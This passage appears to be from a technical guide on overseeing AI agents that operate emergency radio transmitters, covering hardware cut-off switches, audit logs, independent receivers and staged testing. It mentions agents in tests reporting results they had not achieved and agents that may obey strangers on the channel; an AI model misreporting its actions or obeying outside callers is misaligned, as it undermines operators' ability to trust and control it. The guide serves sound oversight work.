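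Cutting off a message partway through can also change its meaning. "Leave Mill Street if the water reaches the bridge" becomes an evacuation order if the operator stops it after "Street", so the operator should follow any interruption with a correction.

To interrupt in time, the operator has to hear what the station is transmitting. Text on a screen shows only what the agent intended to send, and headphones connected to the computer play the audio before it reaches the radio. A separate receiver on the assigned channel is better evidence because it picks up the transmitted signal. If the screen shows a transmission but this receiver is silent, the signal may be on the wrong channel or may not be going out.

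Other people on the channel have less control. RadioShaq has a "break-in" setting that is on by default, but the documentation describes it only as allowing break-in. Even if the setting lets a caller interrupt, the agent would hear that caller only if it paused to listen during long messages.

### A switch that the agent cannot operate

A cut-off should work even if the agent has crashed or ignores commands. The simplest one is a switch in the radio's power lead. Turning it off stops a transmission in progress and prevents the next one, whereas a time-out timer may allow the agent to transmit again. The switch should stay off until a person turns it back on, so a program can't resume transmitting by restarting itself.

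The cut-off switch has to disconnect every power source, because a radio with its own battery will keep running after someone unplugs it from the wall. If the station is on a remote hill, a separate phone or radio link can control the switch. That link should not depend on the agent's computer or internet connection, because a fault in either may be the reason someone needs to use the switch.

An agent's statement that it has stopped is poor evidence that it has. Some agents in Shah and colleagues' tests reported results they had not achieved. A power meter in the antenna cable or a nearby receiver will show whether the transmitter is off.

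Cutting the power also stops everyone else from using the radio, including the operator who needs to send a correction. A shelter should therefore have a second radio for people, with its own power supply. If it can't afford one, the next best choice is a switch that disconnects the agent's computer but leaves the hand microphone working. This switch stops the agent from keying the transmitter again, but it might not release a radio that is already stuck transmitting, so the power switch is still necessary.

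### Who may use the cut-off

Anyone at the station should be allowed to turn the transmitter off if it seems to be blocking a channel or sending something dangerous. A mistaken shutdown would silence the station for a few minutes, but waiting for permission could leave a crew unable to call for help. Turning the transmitter back on is less urgent and requires more knowledge, so the station's control operator or another authorised person should do it, after checking with the communications unit leader if the station uses an incident channel.

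The communications unit leader should also be able to order an agent off the incident's channels, but may be kilometres away from the switch. During the 2021 Idaho wildfire, the operations section chief had to leave the fire and drive to an airstrip to stop Jason Frawley's transmissions. An agent's owner can spare the leader a similar trip by providing a phone number for someone who can reach the switch at any hour. The station should transmit its call sign so that crews know whom to call.

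A crew might not have time to telephone, so the agent could obey a spoken order to stop from anyone on the channel but require authentication before it resumes. A prankster could use this to silence the station, which is probably an acceptable risk for a station that sends river levels. At a shelter with no other way to call for help, the agent should instead alert a person in the building, who can decide whether it should stop. Speech recognition may also miss the order, so spoken orders can only supplement the switch.

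### If the agent loses contact with its operator

An operator who controls a station over the internet may lose contact with it just as the disaster gets worse. The agent's response then depends on how its owner set it up. In RadioShaq's confirm_first mode, the agent holds its replies and transmits nothing. In the timed mode, it answers every call after 30 seconds, so replies that the operator would have supervised go out automatically.

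Going silent would be worse if the agent were a shelter's only link to the outside. Suppose floodwater cuts the internet connection, and later a man in the shelter has a heart attack. Nobody there can operate the radio. If the agent has shut down its transmitter, it can't pass on the call for an ambulance, even though the radio still works.

Continuing to transmit would be worse than going silent if the agent kept sending information that was no longer true. Suppose it announces every ten minutes that the bridge on the evacuation route is open. The operator loses contact with the agent, and the bridge then collapses. The agent could keep directing drivers to the bridge all night. If it went silent, they would at least have to find out about the route from someone else.

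The owner can decide in advance which messages may continue if the control link fails. Routine reports and road information should stop, but the agent could still prepare a call for help and sound an alarm in the building so that someone comes to the radio. The law may allow less. For an amateur station under remote control, Part 97 limits transmission to three minutes when the control link malfunctions, although its provisions for stations in distress may permit a call for help.

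The agent also needs a reliable way to tell when it has lost contact. Suppose it checks the link every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and 1% of checks fail at random. If a single failed check stopped the transmitter, there would be about 86 false stops a day. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce this to about one every four months, and the agent would still react to a real loss within about 30 seconds. Failures tend to cluster in a disaster, so false stops would be more common than this estimate.

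RadioShaq's field station settings let the station store up to 1,000 items while it can't reach its headquarters server, but none of them stops the transmitter when the link fails. That is reasonable if an operator is sitting beside the radio, but an owner who relies on headquarters to supervise the station would have to add a separate cut-off.

Before going silent, the agent could transmit one short notice: "This station has lost its operator and will stop sending road reports." Otherwise, listeners might take the lack of new warnings to mean the roads are safe.

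## What must be recorded and tested to show that the system is safe?

After somebody stops a faulty agent, its owner has to find out what went wrong before turning it back on. That requires an audit log, a time-stamped record of what the agent heard, decided and transmitted, and of who approved its actions. Testers need the same records to count the agent's errors.

### What the log should contain

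| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Received audio | What the caller said |
| Transcript and the recogniser's confidence | Whether the software misheard the caller |
| The model's full input and its request to transmit | Whether the model misread an accurate transcript |
| Versions of the model and other software | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| The transmit check's verdict and the limits it used | Whether the check worked and had current limits |
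| Approver and time of approval | Who accepted the message, and how long they had to review it |
| Frequency, power and location | Whom the signal could have reached |
| Start and stop times | How long the station occupied the channel |
| Audio sent | What the station played into the radio |

By default, RadioShaq can give the model up to 40 recent messages and seven days of daily summaries along with the latest call, so the same request might get a different answer tomorrow. An investigator who replays only the request may not be able to reproduce the fault.

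The log should also include calls that the agent ignored. RadioShaq's default minimum confidence for a transcript is 0.6. If the software discards a faint call for help because its transcript scores below that level, a log of completed requests will contain no record of the call.

Other radio services already keep some of these records. Under the US rules in the eCFR, public coast stations, which serve ships from the shore, must log equipment failures, every measurement of the transmitter's frequency, and any correction made. Syfert's *47 C.F.R. § 87.109*, a copy of the rule for certain aviation stations, requires a description of any harmful interference, including its time, character, frequency and source where practicable. In the shared 3.5 GHz band, the FCC requires spectrum access systems to keep most records for at least 60 months. Part 97 has no general logging requirement for amateurs,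 so volunteers choose whether to keep a log.

### What RadioShaq records

RadioShaq keeps few of these records if its owner only turns on radio control. The transmission log also needs a file path, and storage of the voice listener's transcripts is off by default.

If the owner enters a path, RadioShaq writes its log to a text file with one record per line. *solves review comments*, a change to its code for software-defined radios, shows that after a test tone the software passes the frequency, duration, mode, device, operator and whether the transmission succeeded to the log. The software doesn't pass the transmitter's power, the model version or any audio or transcript. Another part of the code always leaves the operator blank.

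Even an owner who sets the path may not get a file. In the discussion of another change, *adds hackrf* (Josephrp, 2026), the automated code reviewer Greptile reported that the service for remote software-defined radios looked for the path under a different name from the one in the main configuration, so the service could transmit without writing to the file or warning anybody. Greptile may be wrong, and the developer may have fixed the problem since March 2026. An owner can check by transmitting into a dummy load and looking for a new line in the file.

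Other software for volunteers records more context. DAPPS's *Transmission audit log* describes an amateur packet-data program that stores every outgoing transmission in a permanent table with the reason for it, such as forwarding a message or answering another station. RadioShaq's radio log needs the fields that RadioShaq already records for emergency text messages, including who approved each message, when they approved it and when the software sent it.

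### Clocks, tampering and storage

Investigators can't put events in order if the clocks show different times. A cheap quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day. After three days without a network, two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would be about 10 seconds apart, enough to make a reply seem to come before the question.

A satellite receiver can provide accurate time without the internet, but it may not work indoors. As a simpler safeguard, the operator can read out the time in a routine transmission once per shift. If two recorders pick it up, an investigator can line up their recordings. The system should also number its log entries so that a clock correction can't hide their order.

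Numbering also helps to reveal deleted entries, but anyone who can edit a text file can renumber it. A hash chain makes this harder. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry's hash, hₙ, covers the new record, rₙ, and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ).

In a hash-chained log, altering one record changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the computer could still recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should copy the latest hash somewhere else at the end of each shift, even if only onto a paper form. The chain can't reveal a transmission that the software never logged.

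The log has to work without a network. At RadioShaq's default rate of 16,000 audio samples a second and two bytes per sample, a continuous recording takes about 2.8 gigabytes a day, so two weeks fit on a 64-gigabyte memory card. If the card fills up or fails, the transmit check should block further requests from the agent, but people can still use the hand microphone.

A crash can destroy the most important log entries. Docker, whose sandboxes isolate AI agents from the rest of a computer, writes audit records to a temporary file. By default, it completes the file after 5 minutes, 1,000 events or 50 mebibytes, whichever comes first. Someone who copied only completed files after a crash could miss the last few minutes of records. A radio station should write an entry to permanent storage before it keys the transmitter and another when the transmission ends. If the computer crashes between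 the two, the unmatched first entry shows that a transmission may have begun.

These recordings will contain names, addresses and medical details. CISA (2025) advises emergency call centres to encrypt data and give access only to people who need it. It also notes that an outside company may process the data, as would happen if the agent used an online speech recogniser. A volunteer group could delete audio after, say, 30 days unless somebody has reported a fault, but organisations covered by the EU's AI Act must generally keep logs for at least six months. Deleting the audio won't break the hash chain if the chain contains only the hash of each recording.

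### What left the antenna

A command log records what the software sent to the radio, but the radio may have done something else because of a loose cable, a wrong power setting or a fault in the radio's own software.

Greptile described how this could happen in RadioShaq. In one fallback method for controlling a software-defined radio, the program stopped the transmitter immediately after starting it, so a real radio that sends data in the background would transmit almost nothing. The software's test missed the problem because its simulated radio finished sending before the next command arrived. If the program then logged a success, the log would show a transmission that nobody could have received.

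An independent receiver closes most of this gap. It needs its own antenna, power supply, clock and storage, and the agent must not be able to change its recordings. RadioShaq supports a listen-only station made from a Raspberry Pi and an inexpensive radio receiver. This hardware would be suitable if it kept its own copy of what it received. A dispatch centre's existing voice recorder may also work if the agent uses one of the centre's channels.

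The receiver should cover more than the assigned channel, or it will miss a transmission on the wrong channel. If it is too close to the transmitter, it may overload and register false signals. A second receiver a few kilometres away helps to distinguish these from real ones. A power meter in the antenna cable adds evidence that the signal came from this station and not from another on the same channel.

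The operator also needs to know that the monitoring equipment is working. By default, RadioShaq's live audio display receives, every second, a placeholder with the state "idle" and no signal measurement. An operator could mistake this for a quiet channel. A regular test transmission would show whether the receiver is picking anything up.

### A blocked channel at 14:07

At 14:07, a fire crew reports that somebody is blocking channel 9. A nearby shelter has an agent that sends supply requests on channel 5 and may also send brief road warnings on channel 9. In this invented case, there are five likely explanations:

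| Cause | Records that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Wrong instruction | The operator typed "channel 9", and the agent followed the instruction |
| Recognition error | The caller says "five" in the recording, but the transcript reads "nine" |
| Failed transmit check | The check allowed a three-minute message despite a 20-second limit |
| Stuck transmitter | The power meter registered a signal after the software told the radio to stop |
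| Unrelated station | The independent receiver picked up a signal on channel 9 while the shelter's power meter read zero |

The investigators collect these records:

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:55 | Received audio | A caller asks for the supply list on channel five |
| 14:05:59 | Transcript | "Channel nine", with a confidence of 0.83 |
| 14:06:04 | Agent's request | A 12-second message on channel 9 at 10 watts |
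| 14:06:05 | Transmit check | Allowed |
| 14:06:06 | Command log | Start transmitting |
| 14:06:18 | Command log | Stop transmitting |
| 14:06:06 to 14:08:31 | Power meter | 10 watts |
| 14:06:06 to 14:08:31 | Independent receiver | 12 seconds of speech on channel 9, then a silent signal |
| 14:08:31 | Operator's note | Turned off the power |

The recognition error put the message on the crew's channel, and the stuck transmitter extended the blockage from 12 seconds to 2 minutes and 25 seconds. A 25-second time-out timer would have ended the transmission at 14:06:31, so either the timer failed or the station didn't have one. The transmit check enforced its limits, but those limits let the agent send a supply list on a channel meant for road warnings.

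If the investigators had only the command log, they would see a transmission that ended 42 seconds before the crew's report and might blame another station. With only the fields in RadioShaq's log, they could not tell a recognition error from a wrong instruction, because both lead to the same frequency.

A power reading of zero would show that the shelter's transmitter did not cause the interference. If the agent was transmitting on channel 5, its signal could still have been strong enough to overload the crew's receiver on channel 9. Once the crew no longer needs the channel, the investigators could switch the transmitter off and on to see whether the interference stops and returns, as FCC staff did in Denver.

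### What public-safety bodies advise

Public-safety bodies have started to publish advice on AI, mostly about software that helps people in emergency call centres. CISA's 2025 advice describes AI as decision support and covers transcription, translation and sorting calls. One of its examples is Nashville's emergency communications department, which planned to introduce AI monitoring of radio traffic in late summer 2025, but CISA does not discuss agents that transmit.

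Standards for AI in emergency call centres are still in development. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), based on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews, lists the lack of national standards among the obstacles. APCO International, an association for public-safety communications professionals, announced in October 2025 that it would write a standard. According to its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, the standard will cover training, cybersecurity, ethics and law, among other topics. The announced topics don't include control of a radio transmitter.

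More relevant advice comes from outside emergency communications. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from several countries, covers computers that control physical equipment. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, partly because they can invent information. It also recommends teaching staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors. This advice supports using a fixed transmit check and an independent receiver at a radio station.

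In May 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), advised organisations to introduce AI agents in small steps and limit them to low-risk tasks. It had prepared the underlying guidance with CISA and other partners. In July, it suggested logging agents' actions and outcomes and keeping a way to halt them. The advice is sensible, but a station owner still has to decide what the steps should be and when to stop.

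### Testing in five stages

A station can begin with tests that cannot affect other radio users and move to the next stage only after passing the current one. The limits in this table are examples.

| Stage | Main measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded audio | Share of addresses, numbers and call signs that the agent gets wrong | More than 1% of addresses are wrong and the agent doesn't ask for confirmation |
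| Simulation | Forbidden requests that the transmit check allows | It allows one |
| Cabled radios or a dummy load | Measured frequency, power and duration, compared with the request | The signal exceeds a limit or continues for a second after cut-off |
| Low-power licensed trial | Signal strength inside and outside the planned area | Another user reports interference, or the signal appears on an unplanned channel |
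| Exercise with responders | Correct messages delivered, and the time people wait to speak | The agent delays a safety message, or a real emergency needs the channel or the crew |

Testers should use recorded audio from channels like the ones the agent will use. The speech recogniser must not have been trained on these recordings, which should include static, drills and callers who try to give the agent orders. People need to prepare the correct answers and mark any words they can't make out.

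Testers can simulate failures that would be dangerous or slow to stage, such as an outdated channel plan, a wrong clock or a lost control link. They should also submit forbidden requests directly to the transmit check, because a well-behaved agent may never make one.

Testers can connect two radios with a cable, so that very little of the signal escapes into the air. The cable needs attenuators, devices that weaken the signal, because the transmitter could otherwise destroy the receiver. Reducing 50 watts (47 dBm) to a realistic -70 dBm takes 117 decibels of attenuation. Testers can then unplug the computer in the middle of a message and check that the radio it controls returns to receiving. RadioBench found that a script can run without producing a readable signal, which is a good reason to include a real receiver.

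**Low-power trials.** An authorised operator should choose a suitable frequency and stay beside the cut-off switch. Low power limits the damage from a mistake, but testers can't tell from a low-power trial whether the station will overload nearby radios at full power, so they have to raise the power in steps and measure the effect each time.

**Exercises.** Responders need a separate channel for real emergencies and a clear way to end the exercise. Running half of the scenarios with the agent and half with a person operating the radio would show whether the agent helps more. Without that comparison, testers could miss that an agent slows the crews down even when it delivers every message correctly.

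If a test fails, the team should fix the problem and return to the earliest stage the fix affects. A new microphone cable may require only another test with cabled radios, but a new speech recogniser means starting again with recorded audio.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A run of successful trials does not show that the fault rate is zero. If each trial has the same chance p of a fault and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no faults in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the fault rate:

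p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 transmissions without a fault, the upper bound on the agent's fault rate is about 1%. The test can't show that the rate is lower, because an agent with a 1% fault rate would still complete all 300 without a fault about one time in twenty.

A fault rate of one per cent is high on a busy channel. Ten shelters that each send a report every five minutes make 2,880 transmissions a day, and about 29 of those would have faults. At a rate of one in 10,000, there would be one fault every three or four days.

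Showing that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no faults. With 20-second messages, this is almost seven days of continuous transmission. An agent limited to 2% of the airtime on a live channel would need nearly a year, so most of these trials have to use cabled radios. If one fault occurs and the team keeps testing the same system, the required total rises to about 47,000. If the team changes the system to fix the fault, the earlier trials no longer count towards the bound for anything the change could affect.

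The trials also have to be different enough to count separately. Playing the same recording 30,000 times mostly tests one message, and 300 messages from ten fires may share ten sets of voices, radios and place names. If a fault depends entirely on which fire it is, the 300 messages count as only ten trials, and the exact bound is 26%.

Undetected faults weaken the result further. If the monitoring system catches only 80% of faults, 300 apparently clean trials leave an upper bound of about 1.25% on the fault rate. Testers can measure the detection rate by deliberately causing faults and counting how many the monitoring system catches.

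### Why calm trials overstate safety

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. For example, an agent might have a fault rate of 0.1% on a clear channel and 5% on a noisy one. If 1% of the test messages are noisy, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%.

If 60% of messages are noisy in a disaster, the rate becomes

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 5% ≈ 3%.

The agent's fault rate is 20 times as high, even though the agent has not changed. These figures are invented, but in one scenario noise more than doubled the error rate of SIREN's laptop recogniser.

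Disasters also cause several problems at once. The internet may fail just as the channel fills up, when the operator has been awake all night and the channel plan is out of date. A trial that tests these problems one at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two of them occur together, such as when the operator loses the control link while an approved message is waiting for the channel to clear.

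The team should therefore report results separately for each condition. Three hundred clean trials might include only ten with the internet disconnected, and the bound for that condition would still be 26%. It makes sense to give noise, lost links and power failures a larger share of testing time than they take up in an ordinary week.

### When the model changes

RadioShaq's default language model is "mistral-large-latest", a name that doesn't specify a fixed version, so the provider can replace the model without the owner changing a setting. An agent could pass its tests and later use a different model, and a log that records only the setting would not show the change. The log should store the exact version that the provider reports. For a model on the owner's computer, it can store a hash of the model file.

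Good results from the old model are only weak evidence about the new one. An update might improve the agent's English and also make it more willing to follow orders from strangers. The count of clean trials for the agent's messages therefore restarts at zero after an update. Tests of the transmit check, the time-out timer and the power switch remain valid if those parts have not changed, which is another reason to keep them separate from the model.

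The owner can recover some of that evidence quickly by replaying old recordings. Two thousand varied calls without a serious error would give an upper bound of about 0.15% on the serious error rate for calls like those. The owner should run each call more than once, because RadioShaq's default temperature of 0.1 leaves some randomness in the model's answers. The replay should also include every call that led to a past fault.

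Owners can avoid surprises by choosing a fixed model version and postponing updates during an incident. If the provider withdraws that version, the agent can return to drafting messages for a person to send until the new version has passed the tests.
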